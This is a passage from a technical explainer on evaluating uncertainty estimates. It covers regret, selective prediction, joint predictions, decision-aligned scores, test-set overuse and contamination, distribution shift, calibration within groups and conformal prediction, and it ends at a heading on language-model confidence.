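To test an epistemic estimate, Paplhám and colleagues reject the images with the highest estimates first and measure the average regret of those that remain. They repeat this at every level of coverage (the fraction of images kept) and take the area under the curve. They rescale the area so that 0 means the estimate ranked the images as well as possible and 1 means it ranked them no better than chance.

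### When to decline an answer

Suppose a hospital wants its model to answer as many cases as possible, while keeping both the average loss and the average regret on those cases below set limits. Let $A(x)$ be the loss that even the best possible predictor would expect on input $x$, and $E(x)$ the model's regret there. The model's expected loss is $A(x) + E(x)$. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule accepts an input if

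$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x) \;\le\; \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$ and some weight $\lambda$ between 1/2 and 1, which depend on the two limits. The theorem assumes that the average loss is finite and that ties at the threshold have probability zero.

The proof puts a price on each limit. Accepting an input uses up $A + E$ of the loss limit, at a price $\nu_r$ per unit, and $E$ of the regret limit, at a price $\nu_\gamma$. The total price is

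$$\nu_r A(x) + (\nu_r + \nu_\gamma)\,E(x)$$

and the best rule accepts every input whose price is below a fixed amount. Regret counts towards both limits and $A$ towards only one, so regret never has the smaller weight. Dividing by $2\nu_r + \nu_\gamma$ makes the two weights add up to one.

If only the average loss matters, $\lambda$ is 1/2 and the rule rejects the inputs with the highest expected loss, as in ordinary selective prediction. If only regret matters, $\lambda$ is 1. Suppose people are evenly split between "cat" and "dog" on one photograph, and the model also gives 50% to each. Then $A$ is 0.69 and $E$ is 0. On a second photograph, everyone agrees on "cat" but the model gives it only 55%, so $A$ is 0 and $E$ is 0.60. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the rule rejects the ambiguous photograph first. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.54, it rejects the clear one first. Rejecting the clear one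 first makes sense if rejected photographs go to a human expert, who could settle the clear case but not the ambiguous one.

The rule uses the true values of $A$ and $E$, whereas a real system has only estimates. Paplhám and colleagues tried combining separate estimates of the two to suit any given pair of limits, and found little benefit across their datasets. On two DCIC datasets where expected loss and regret clearly ranked the images differently, the best combination came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal trade-off than the best single estimate.

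### Different tests pick different winners

Researchers more often judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty on two tasks that don't require the true probabilities. In out-of-distribution detection, the estimate should be higher for inputs from a different source, such as photographs of classes the network never trained on. In active learning, researchers use the estimate to choose which examples people label next, then measure the model's accuracy after retraining.

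The ideal score for each task differs from regret. For out-of-distribution detection, it is how common an input is in the other source divided by how common it is in the training source, which doesn't depend on the labels. For active learning with one new label, it is how much that label would reduce the retrained model's expected loss over all inputs. A model may have high regret on a very unusual photograph, but labelling that photograph would hardly improve the model's predictions on others.

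Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on these tasks, using the same trained networks except in active learning, which requires retraining. The table shows how closely each task's ranking of the methods agreed with the ranking by regret. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The bottom row compares regret rankings from separate training runs to show how much chance alone changes the order. The out-of-distribution images were CIFAR-100 photographs for CIFAR-10H, images from the other datasets in the suite for DCIC, and the faces of drawings, dolls and animals for APPA-REAL.

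| Compared with the regret ranking | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret in another training run | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

Success at out-of-distribution detection or active learning is therefore weak evidence that a method estimates regret well. On DCIC, even the true regret was a poor way to choose images for active learning. Labelling the images where it was highest worked about as well as labelling random ones, or worse. Standard scores, such as the entropy of the prediction, generally worked better.

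The rankings of four methods on CIFAR-10H show how much the tests' results can differ. DDU measures how unusual an image's internal features are compared with those of the training images. Evidential networks output a distribution over probabilities, and SWAG averages networks whose weights resemble those found late in training.

| Method | Out-of-distribution detection | Active learning | Ordering of regret (log loss) | Ordering of regret (Brier) | Amount of regret (log loss) |
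|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1st | 1st | 8th | 4th | 3rd |
| DDU | 2nd | 13th | 5th | 5th | 4th |
| Evidential network | 5th | 3rd | 1st | 13th | 14th |
| SWAG | 11th | 4th | 2nd | 1st | 1st |

The last column uses the area before rescaling, which depends on both how much regret a model has and how well the estimate orders it. Evidential networks ordered their log-loss regret best but had the most of it, about six times as much as the deep ensemble. Uniform underconfidence could explain both results. People agree on most CIFAR-10 photographs, so a network that gives the right class 40% on one and 60% on another has regrets of about 0.92 and 0.51, and its confidence orders them correctly. Paplhám and colleagues did not test this explanation. A tester who saw only the rescaled area could easily choose a model with very poor probabilities.

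Selective prediction is the exception, and it is convenient because it needs only one label per image. It agreed with regret because regret made up most of the networks' expected loss (69% on CIFAR-10H), so ranking images by expected loss or by regret gave nearly the same order. This agreement can break down as models improve. When Paplhám and colleagues trained networks on the full set of human labels for each DCIC image instead of one label, the typical share of regret fell from 59% to 37%. On one of the tree-species datasets, the correlation between the rankings of methods by selective prediction and by regret was then only 0.25.

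### Do annotators supply the true probabilities?

The comparison assumes that the spread of human labels is the true distribution. Sampling error is a small problem on CIFAR-10H. If people are evenly split on a photograph, a model that correctly gives 50% to each class still has an average log-loss regret of about 0.01 against 50 random labels, because the labels rarely split evenly. With five labels, the average would be about 0.12. By comparison, a network trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images had an average regret of 0.34.

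A more basic difficulty is that annotators can agree and be wrong. If fifty radiologists all miss a tumour on a scan, the reference probability of a tumour is zero, and a model that correctly suspects one has high regret. People can also disagree about a blurry photograph of an animal that was certainly a cat. Human labels show how people would answer, which may not be what the model's user wants to know. This problem is smallest for APPA-REAL, where the task is to predict how old a face looks, so people's guesses are the outcome.

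Paplhám and colleagues call the annotators' distribution a benchmark reference and acknowledge that regret against it mixes several kinds of error. Some of the regret comes from too little data, and some from a network that can't represent the right answer or whose training didn't find it. Lack of data seems to matter a great deal. When they retrained networks on randomly chosen images, average regret fell from 2.19 with 2,000 labels to 0.59 with 10,000.

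### Ten tosses instead of one

Joint predictions can test for ignorance without repeated human labels. The model gives a probability to a combination of outcomes instead of one outcome at a time. Suppose one coin is fair, and another always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which side. For either coin, the probability of heads on the next toss is 50%. The probability of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin and 1 in 2 for the other.

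A single toss tests only the forecaster's average probability of heads, $\bar{p}$. With two tosses, the spread matters too:

$$P(\text{two heads}) = \mathbb{E}[p^2] = \bar{p}^2 + \text{Var}(p)$$

For the fair coin this is 0.25 + 0, and for the coin that always lands the same way it is 0.25 + 0.25. If the second coin lands heads ten times, a forecaster who treated it as fair has a total log loss of 6.93, and one who knew it always lands the same way, but not which way, has a total log loss of 0.69.

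The difference matters when a player can learn from the first toss. Suppose the player has ten tosses, may choose either coin each time, and wins £1 for every head. Tossing only the fair coin wins £5 on average. It is better to toss the fixed coin first, keep using it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to the fair one. This plan wins £10 half the time and an average of £4.50 the other half, or £7.25 overall. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that a model with a small joint log loss leads to nearly optimal choices in every decision problem, while in some problems a model with a small log loss on single outcomes leads to choices no better than random guessing.

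An ordinary network treats outcomes as independent, so its joint probability is the product of its single ones. An ensemble of $M$ networks can do better by multiplying within each network first and then averaging:

$$\hat{P}(y_1,\dots,y_\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} p_m(y_t \mid x_t)$$

Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 90% on each of two photographs, and another gives it 10% on each. Averaging the two networks' joint probabilities gives a (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 41%, chance that both photographs show cats. Multiplying the average probabilities for each photograph would give 25%.

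In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this kind. They generated two-class problems with two input features, used random networks to set the true probabilities, and trained seven methods on 1 to 1,000 examples. The table gives the average divergence from the true distribution for five of the methods.

| Method | One outcome | Ten outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
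| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods were almost indistinguishable when judged on one outcome at a time. On ten outcomes together, the plain ensemble and dropout were still about level with a single network, but Langevin sampling and the ensemble with prior functions were clearly better. Prior functions are fixed random networks added to each member of an ensemble to keep the members different where there are no data. Langevin sampling draws many networks from an approximate Bayesian posterior and needs far more computation.

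The researchers then used the methods to choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards. Methods with a lower joint loss gave up less reward, while the loss on single outcomes was not significantly related to how much reward a method gave up.

These are small artificial problems, and the networks that generated the data resembled the ones being tested. In later experiments on ImageNet by the same group, adding a small extra network, the epinet, to a ResNet left its loss on single images about the same but gave a lower joint loss than an ensemble of 100 networks. The 2026 comparison of fourteen methods did not include joint prediction.

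Joint prediction is harder to test on real data than on generated problems. Two photographs drawn at random usually have little in common, so learning the label of one barely changes the right forecast for the other. Osband and colleagues note that random batches might have to be very large to distinguish the methods, so they used a special sampling scheme instead. Repeating a photograph with its one recorded label would not work, because the label would be the same every time, like the fixed coin, and the test would favour models that treat all uncertainty as ignorance.

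### Scoring the decisions that a forecast leads to

Because the tests disagree, some researchers start from the decision a forecast will inform. Suppose a hospital treats patients whose predicted risk of infection is above a threshold. If missing an infection is nine times as harmful as treating a healthy patient, the best threshold is 10%. Now suppose one model predicts 8% and another predicts 40% for patients whose true risk is 15%. The first model is closer to the truth and has the better expected log loss and Brier score, but a hospital using it would leave these patients untreated. If a missed infection counts as 0.9 units of harm and an unnecessary treatment as 0.1, the expected harm per patient is 0.135 with the first model and 0.085 with the second.

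Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, build on an older result that log loss and the Brier score are averages of such costs over all thresholds. If $y$ is 1 for an infected patient and 0 for a healthy one, and $f$ is the predicted risk, then

$$\text{score}(f,y) = \int_0^1 \text{cost}_c(f,y)\,\pi(c)\,dc$$

where a missed infection costs $1-c$, an unnecessary treatment costs $c$, and $\pi(c)$ is the weight on each threshold. The Brier score has the same weight, 2, everywhere. Log loss has weight $1/(c(1-c))$, which grows without limit near 0 and 1. The error rate puts all its weight on a threshold of 50%, where both mistakes cost the same.

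A measure is decision-aligned if it always ranks models in the same order as their average usefulness under some fixed weighting of decisions. ECE is not decision-aligned for choices such as whether to treat a patient. The result of treating one patient doesn't depend on the forecasts for others, but a forecast's effect on ECE depends on which others share its bin. AUROC-type measures fail for a similar reason. None of the standard measures studied is aligned with picking the best few items from a long list, because only the chosen items affect the result.

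They propose choosing $\pi$ to match the decisions people are likely to face and using the resulting average cost as the score, which is always proper. They also call the weights behind log loss and the Brier score pathological, which seems too strong. If a missed fault costs an airline 10,000 times as much as a needless inspection, its threshold for inspecting is about 0.01%, which is in the region that log loss emphasises.

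In tests on ten classifiers and ten regression models, the new scores matched the models' usefulness better than standard measures did. The evidence is weaker for a messier problem, in which a wind farm decides when to bid in an electricity market. The models' rankings by the new scores had a median correlation of 0.16 with their rankings by profit, compared with −0.24 to 0.09 for the standard measures. A correlation of 0.16 means that about 58% of pairs of models were in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. The range of correlations across resampled test sets included zero.

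Estienne and colleagues apply the same idea to systems that give an answer and an uncertainty $u$, which is one minus the confidence. A wrong answer costs 1 if the user accepts it, a right answer costs nothing, and rejecting an answer costs $\gamma$. The best policy is to reject whenever $u$ is above $\gamma$. Since $\gamma$ varies between users, their score, ECUAS, averages the cost over all values of $\gamma$, with weights proportional to $\gamma^{n-1}$. When there are very many possible answers, the score for one answer is

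$$\text{ECUAS}_0 = u - w\ln u, \qquad \text{ECUAS}_n = u^{n+1} + w\,\frac{n+1}{n}\,(1-u^n) \;\text{ for } n > 0$$

where $w$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With $n = 1$, this equals the Brier score of the confidence plus 1 for a wrong answer, so the average is the Brier score plus the error rate. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence scores 4.62 with $n = 0$ and 1.98 with $n = 1$. As $n$ grows, the average approaches the ordinary error rate. Estienne and colleagues recommend $n = 0$ where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

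Unlike AURC and AUGRC, this score depends on the confidence values themselves as well as their order. In one experiment, recalibrating the image network VGG19 on CIFAR-100 cut its ECE from 0.197 to 0.044. AURC worsened slightly, from 0.082 to 0.092, but $\text{ECUAS}_0$ improved from 0.97 to 0.50, on a scale where always stating the base rates scores 1. On a news classification task, the language model GPT-2 had an $\text{ECUAS}_0$ of 1.00, so its uncorrected probabilities were no better than the base rates for deciding which answers to accept, even though its log loss was 0.81 on the same scale.

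Traub and colleagues regard sensitivity to calibration as a drawback because it mixes a second quality into a test of ranking, while Estienne and colleagues regard AURC's lack of it as a major flaw. The better choice depends on how the user sets the threshold. An office that calculates from its costs that it should check every email below 99% confidence needs the 99% to be accurate. If the office instead tries several thresholds on labelled emails and keeps the one with the lowest cost, only the order of the confidence scores matters, and Estienne and colleagues accept that ECUAS may then be the wrong score.

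## When does a test-set result stop being reliable?

If an office tries several confidence thresholds on its labelled emails and keeps the one with the lowest cost, that measured cost probably underestimates the cost on new emails, because a threshold can come out lowest partly by luck. The same problem arises when a developer uses test data to pick a stopping epoch, a temperature or a model.

### Choosing on the test set

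Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of a spam filter. Each has an average confidence of 93% and would get 90% of future emails right, so each is overconfident by three percentage points. On a test set of 1,000 emails, each version's measured accuracy varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.95 points. If the versions made unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 would score about 91.8% on average, because the highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the developer kept that version, they would report an overconfidence of 1.2 points instead of three. With 1,000 versions, the best would score about 93% and would not appear overconfident.

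A larger test set shrinks this bias. With 100,000 emails, the best of 20 versions would gain less than 0.2 points.

Fitting a temperature on the test set does less harm, because it adjusts only one number. The average log loss on the examples used for fitting is too low by roughly $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of fitted parameters and $n$ the number of examples. For one temperature and 1,000 examples, that is 0.001. Small samples are riskier. In its smallest setting, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* fitted separate temperatures for different types of question on only 14 held-back items. Temperatures fitted to so few items can easily be wrong, and the loss on those same items wouldn't reveal it.

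The choice of epoch can matter much more. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) followed language models through ten epochs of fine-tuning and measured how well confidence scores separated good outputs from bad ones. This measure, on which 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance, fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next. The best confidence score also changed with the epoch, so developers have to choose the two together. Ten epochs and twelve scores give 120 combinations, and if developers use the test set to pick the best one, luck can considerably inflate its result.

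A sound order of work keeps the test set out of all these choices:

1. Set the test data aside before any training, and keep related examples on the same side of the split. If one patient has five scans, all five go to the same set.
2. Fit the model, choose the epoch and confidence score, and correct the probabilities, using only the training, validation and calibration sets.
3. Write down which scores to report, how many bins to use and which models to compare.
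4. Run the test once and report the result, even if it is disappointing.

If a bad result sends the developer back to step 2, the next version needs new test data.

A few hundred examples are too few to divide into four separate sets. Cross-validation instead leaves out each part of the data in turn, trains a model on the rest, and tests it on the part left out. Scikit-learn fits its corrections in the same way. A developer who divides 500 examples into five parts gets 500 forecasts, each from a model that never saw the example. Each time, the developer has to choose the epoch and temperature using only the four training parts, because choosing them by the score on the fifth would make that score unreliable.

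Five-fold cross-validation on 500 examples tests five models trained on 400 examples each, so it evaluates the training procedure more than the final model, which is trained on all 500. The five models also share most of their training data, so their results are not independent and the usual standard error can be too small.

### Paying for the choice of threshold

Sometimes a developer has to choose a confidence threshold and certify it on the same data. In *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, Basu (2026) studies a digital assistant that stores its answers to common requests. A small classifier decides what the user is asking for, and if its confidence is above a threshold, the assistant reuses the stored answer. The developer wants the lowest threshold at which no more than, say, 10% of all requests get a wrong stored answer.

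For a single threshold fixed in advance, a standard inequality says that the true error share is at most the measured share plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.1$, this allowance is 3.4 percentage points. If the developer tries 100 thresholds and keeps the best, the simplest correction replaces $1/\delta$ with $100/\delta$, which raises the allowance to 5.9 points.

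The developer can avoid most of this penalty by testing the thresholds in order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first one that fails. Lowering the threshold can only increase the share of requests with a wrong stored answer, so once one threshold is unsafe, all the later ones are too. The procedure can therefore certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one passes by mistake, which has a probability of at most $\delta$. This returns the allowance to 3.4 points. On a set of 1,102 requests, Basu found that this method let the assistant answer 94.0% from storage, up from 73.8%, with the same 10% limit.

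### How much has reuse of public test sets mattered?

For years, researchers have compared image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets and built on the designs that scored best. This may lead to what *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) calls test-set overfitting, a gap between accuracy on the test set and accuracy on the distribution the test set came from.

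To measure this gap, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for both collections by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reusing the old test sets had done little damage. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, because their designers had the most time to adapt to the old images, but each point of improvement on the old test set came with more than one point on the new one.

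*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers the explanation that real classifiers tend to fail on the same images. The 20 versions in the spam example made unrelated mistakes. If the mistakes of any two versions instead have correlation $\rho$, the lucky gain of the best one is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.75, the gain falls from 1.8 points to 0.9. The paper also mentions other possible reasons, such as researchers paying attention only to models that beat the previous record.

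These studies measured accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about uncertainty scores. A company's private test set of 500 examples is also much easier to overfit through repeated use than CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn from so much text that their training data may include the test questions, a problem called contamination. This can make a model look less overconfident than it is. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with 95% confidence. It gets 99% right on the 400 questions that were in its training data, but only 80% right on the other 600. Its overall accuracy is 87.6%, so it appears overconfident by 7.4 percentage points, but on new questions it is overconfident by 15.

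Even one copy of a test set in the training data can greatly lower a model's loss on that test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small language models, of up to 344 million parameters, on web text with or without a test set of mathematics problems. The researchers used the uncontaminated models to estimate the test loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. Including a single copy of the test set in the training data was enough to bring a model's loss below that estimate. Further training on fresh data reduced the effect.

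Test questions that appear only once in the training data are also the hardest to detect. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, used pairs of eight-billion-parameter models that differed only in whether their training data included certain test questions. They tried several statistics for detecting memorisation from a model's probabilities. For questions with one copy in the training data, the statistics had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.56, hardly better than guessing. With 64 or 256 copies, the AUROC was above 0.98.

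Removing the memorised questions doesn't always fix the score. If the memorised questions were mostly hard, the rest are easier than the original test, and accuracy on them is still too high. Wei and colleagues propose that developers deliberately add a few test questions to the training data at known rates. Developers can use these questions to see what memorisation looks like in that model, and about ten were enough to calibrate a simple detector. To correct for difficulty, the developer also has to estimate how the model would have answered the memorised questions without having seen them, which takes much more data.

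In *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026) trained one model on half of a multiple-choice test and a comparison model on the other half, so that both learned the format but only one had seen the first half's questions. Contamination raised the probability of the correct answers. They then trained several contaminated models on the same data in different orders. These models agreed closely on easy questions, but the probability they gave the right answer varied more on hard questions they had memorised.

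The correction therefore multiplies a high probability by $1-2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the contaminated models' probabilities for the right answer. With $\sigma = 0.2$, a probability of 90% becomes 54%. The correction brought the models' probabilities closer to those of the comparison model than rewording the questions or shuffling the choices did. It requires the answer key, so it can correct a benchmark score but not the confidence a user sees.

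### Does contamination distort calibration or only accuracy?

Contamination can raise every model's score without changing their order. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared accuracy on original test questions with accuracy on reworded ones. The original wording gave models deliberately trained on the test an advantage of 18.7 percentage points. Yet across 47 public models, the rankings on the original and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.997. This is reassuring for someone who only wants the most accurate model, but not for someone who needs to know whether a model is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, because inflated accuracy hides overconfidence even if every model's score rises equally.

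Forecasting questions let us examine the probabilities more directly, because each has a date on which the answer became known. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models for the probability of various events. Ten were large models run by AI companies and five were small ones that run on a local computer. He averaged the forecasts within each group and compared those for all 208 original questions with those for 94 that were settled after every model's training data ended.

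| Averaged forecast | Brier score, all 208 questions | Brier score, 94 clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten large models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Five small models | 0.345 | 0.340 |

The small models are a rough control. Four of them had training data that ended by June 2024, about when the first questions were settled, so they had little chance to memorise answers. The small models' score hardly changed on the clean questions, which suggests that these questions were not simply harder. The large models' score became much worse, and most of their advantage disappeared. On the clean questions, both groups did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting 50% every time.

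Douven also checked whether the models were more confident about events they could have read about. For eleven models, some questions had been settled before their training data ended. All eleven were more accurate on those questions, by 5 to 26 points, but only two gave significantly more extreme probabilities. Contamination therefore raised accuracy without a clear rise in confidence for most of the models, so a test made up of old questions would show a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy than the same model has on new ones.

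This time the order of the models did change. The ranking on all 208 questions had a correlation of only 0.53 with the ranking on the clean ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth. The models' training data ended at different times, from March 2023 to August 2025, so some were trained on many more of the answers than others. With only 94 clean questions, chance must also account for part of the change.

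However, a model has not necessarily memorised a result just because it predates the end of the model's training data. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested three models on 500 scientific advances from before and after the end of their training data. Without web search, ECE was higher on the later advances in eight of twelve comparisons and lower in four. GPT-5.4's ECE rose from 0.109 to 0.152 on yes-or-no questions, while DeepSeek R1's fell from 0.497 to 0.278 on date predictions. Accuracy on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions also changed little between the two periods, so the models had probably not learned most of the earlier results in a form they could recall.

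Contamination of the calibration data can also change which method looks best. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) trained language models to state their confidence in words, then compared that stated confidence with the probabilities of the words in the answer. In a model that had not seen the calibration questions, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.751 against 0.667. In a similar model that had already trained on those questions, word probabilities did slightly better, at 0.892 against 0.873. A developer who tested only the second model would have picked the method that did worse on unseen questions.

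The surest protection is to use questions whose answers did not exist when the model was trained. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) builds a test this way from 300 prediction-market questions. Such a test stays reliable only briefly, because the next generation of models may train on the answers.

### When the data change

A test set that developers kept out of training and used only once can still mislead if the model is later used on different data. The standard early study is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues. They trained image classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on copies damaged in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. They compared single networks with several methods for improving uncertainty estimates, including temperature scaling, dropout and deep ensembles, and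 ran similar tests on ImageNet, text and advertising data.

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the images became more damaged. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on clean images but lost much of its benefit on damaged ones. Deep ensembles held up best overall. The methods' ranking on clean data was therefore a poor predictor of their ranking under shift.

More recent networks have the same problem. In the comparison by Zamyatin and colleagues, the deep ensemble had an ECE of 0.007 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, about as low as a test of 10,000 images can measure, but it still had a 20-point error on heavily corrupted images.

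Temperature scaling fails under distribution shift because the temperature is fitted only to the original data. Suppose a network has 90% confidence and 90% accuracy on clean photographs after scaling. On blurred ones, its confidence drops to 80% but its accuracy drops to 55%. Calibration would now need a higher temperature, but we couldn't determine how much higher from the clean photographs. Shift can also improve calibration by accident. If a network is 77% confident and 86% accurate, like the underconfident ConvNeXt, a shift that lowers its accuracy to 77% without changing its confidence would remove the gap.

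When a shift changes only how common each kind of case is, a tester who knows the new proportions can reweight the existing test results. If children make up 20% of the patients in the test set but will make up 60% in a new clinic, each child's result should get a weight of 3 and each adult's a weight of 0.5. This works only if the model performs as well on children in the new clinic as on those in the test set. Reweighting can't help with a kind of case that the test set doesn't contain.

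A tester can also add a safety margin. Basu considers a guarantee that holds even if the share of wrong stored answers rises by up to $\varepsilon$ after the test. The tester subtracts this margin from the error limit. With a 10% limit, 1,000 examples and an allowance of 5.9 points for choosing among 100 thresholds, a margin of one point leaves 3.1 points for the errors found in the test. With a margin of five points, no threshold would qualify, because the margin and the allowance together exceed the limit. The tester can't determine from the test data how large the margin needs to be.

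Where possible, it is better to collect new test data from the place where people will use the model. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* reaches the same conclusion by varying the amount of training data. Its classifier had an ECE of 9.6% when trained on a tenth of the data and 4.1% when trained on a fifth, but ECE did not improve steadily as data were added. Training-set size was therefore not a substitute for checking calibration on data from actual use.

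### Good on average, wrong for a group

Overall calibration can hide errors that cancel between groups. Suppose a diagnostic model gives every answer with 90% confidence.

| Group | Patients | Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 800 | 760 | 95% | −5 points |
| Children | 200 | 140 | 70% | +20 points |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0 |

Every answer has the same confidence, so changing the bins leaves ECE at zero. But the model makes three times as many errors on children as its confidence implies. A single temperature can't correct both overconfidence on children and underconfidence on the other group, so the developer has to correct the two groups separately or train a model that distinguishes them better.

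If the model moves to the clinic where 60% of patients are children, its overall accuracy falls to 80%. It then appears overconfident by ten percentage points, although it performs the same as before on adults and on children. The original test data would have revealed this fault only if the two groups had been evaluated separately.

Calibration can also vary with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. An average over both kinds of test therefore depends on how many of each it includes.

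Calibration can also change over the course of a task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) studies language models that work through a task in many steps and estimate along the way whether they will succeed. The models were overconfident in the first quarter of a task, underconfident in the middle and overconfident again at the end. Calibration error in the last quarter was 0.233, nearly twice the figure for all steps together. This is a problem because someone monitoring the system would probably step in late in the task.

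The apparent change in calibration between the first quarter and the middle of a task is partly a change in which tasks are being compared. A task with only three steps has its first check a third of the way through, so it contributes nothing to the first quarter. The first-quarter group therefore consists mainly of long tasks, which fail more often.

Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If a tester checks 20 groups in which the model is perfectly calibrated, and flags any gap so large that chance would produce it only 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance of flagging at least one. Gaps are also harder to interpret in small groups. When the model is 90% confident, the standard error in a group of 200 patients is 2.1 points, so a 20-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. In a group of ten, the standard error is 9.5 points, and the same gap could easily be chance. The tester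 should choose the groups before looking at the results, and confirm any surprise on new data.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to produce a set of answers instead of one answer with a confidence. The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%, even if the model's probabilities are wrong. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik proposed the first version in 1998.

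Suppose a developer has a trained image classifier and 999 calibration photographs that were not used to train it. The developer scores each photograph as one minus the probability that the model gave to the true class, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The developer then takes the 900th smallest score as the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the answer set for a new photograph contains every class with a probability of at least 15%. For a photograph with 60% for "cat", 25% for "dog" and 10% for "fox", the set contains "cat" and "dog".

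The guarantee comes from counting. Together with the new photograph's score, there are 1,000 scores. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted order. The true class is in the answer set whenever the new score is among the 900 smallest, and the probability of that is 900/1,000, or 90%. For $n$ calibration examples and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in place

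$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Ties between scores can only raise the probability above the target.

The argument holds even for a poor model. A badly overfitted network gives high scores to the calibration photographs it gets wrong, and would give similar scores to new ones. The high scores raise the threshold, so the answer sets still contain the correct answer 90% of the time.

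Overfitting makes the answer sets larger. Suppose a good network classifies 92% of new photographs correctly, and its 900th smallest score is 0.45. Each answer set then contains only classes with a probability of at least 55%, so no set has more than one class. An overfitted network gets only 80% right, so its 900th smallest score belongs to a photograph it misclassified. If it gave that photograph's true class a probability of 0.2%, every answer set has to include all classes with a probability of at least 0.2%. To reach 90% coverage from 80% accuracy, at least one set in ten must include a class other than the network's first choice. A network that had learned nothing about ten equally common classes would need an average of nine classes per set.

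Overconfidence alone doesn't necessarily enlarge the answer sets. With two classes, multiplying all the logits by ten makes the probabilities more extreme but leaves the order of the scores unchanged. The threshold moves with the scores, so the answer sets stay the same. Larger sets come from wrong answers and poor ordering of doubtful cases, which rescaling doesn't fix.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new photographs. Any one set of 999 calibration examples may give a threshold that is slightly too low or too high. The resulting coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, so it will usually be between 88% and 92%. With 99 examples, the standard deviation is 3 points.

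Conformal prediction also serves a different purpose from a confidence threshold. Basu found that conformal sets for users' requests contained 1.67 classes on average at a 90% target. A doctor may find a short list of possible diagnoses useful, but a digital assistant has to carry out one action, so a limit on wrong actions is more useful to it than a guarantee that the list contains the right one 90% of the time.

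The counting argument fails if the calibration photographs differ from the new ones. If the developer also trained the model on the calibration photographs, their scores are too low, and so is the threshold. The threshold is also too low if the new photographs are harder to classify, for example because they are blurred. If only 70% of their scores fall below the old threshold, the sets contain the correct label only 70% of the time, and the method can't detect this without newly labeled data.

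Even without shift, the guarantee doesn't apply to each input. The sets could contain the truth for 95% of adults and only 70% of children, and with four adults to every child the total would still be 90%. A developer who knows the groups in advance can calculate a separate threshold for each. Each group needs at least nine calibration examples for a 90% target, and many more for steady coverage. The developer can't do this for every individual patient, because a particular combination of age, symptoms and test results may appear in the calibration data once or not at all.

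## Does language models' confidence hold up on new questions?

A tester first has to decide what counts as a language model's confidence, because the model produces text. With an image classifier, the tester knows which number to check because the classifier produces one probability for each class. The three common ways to get a number from a language model can give very different results for the same answer.

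### Token probabilities, repeated answers and stated percentages

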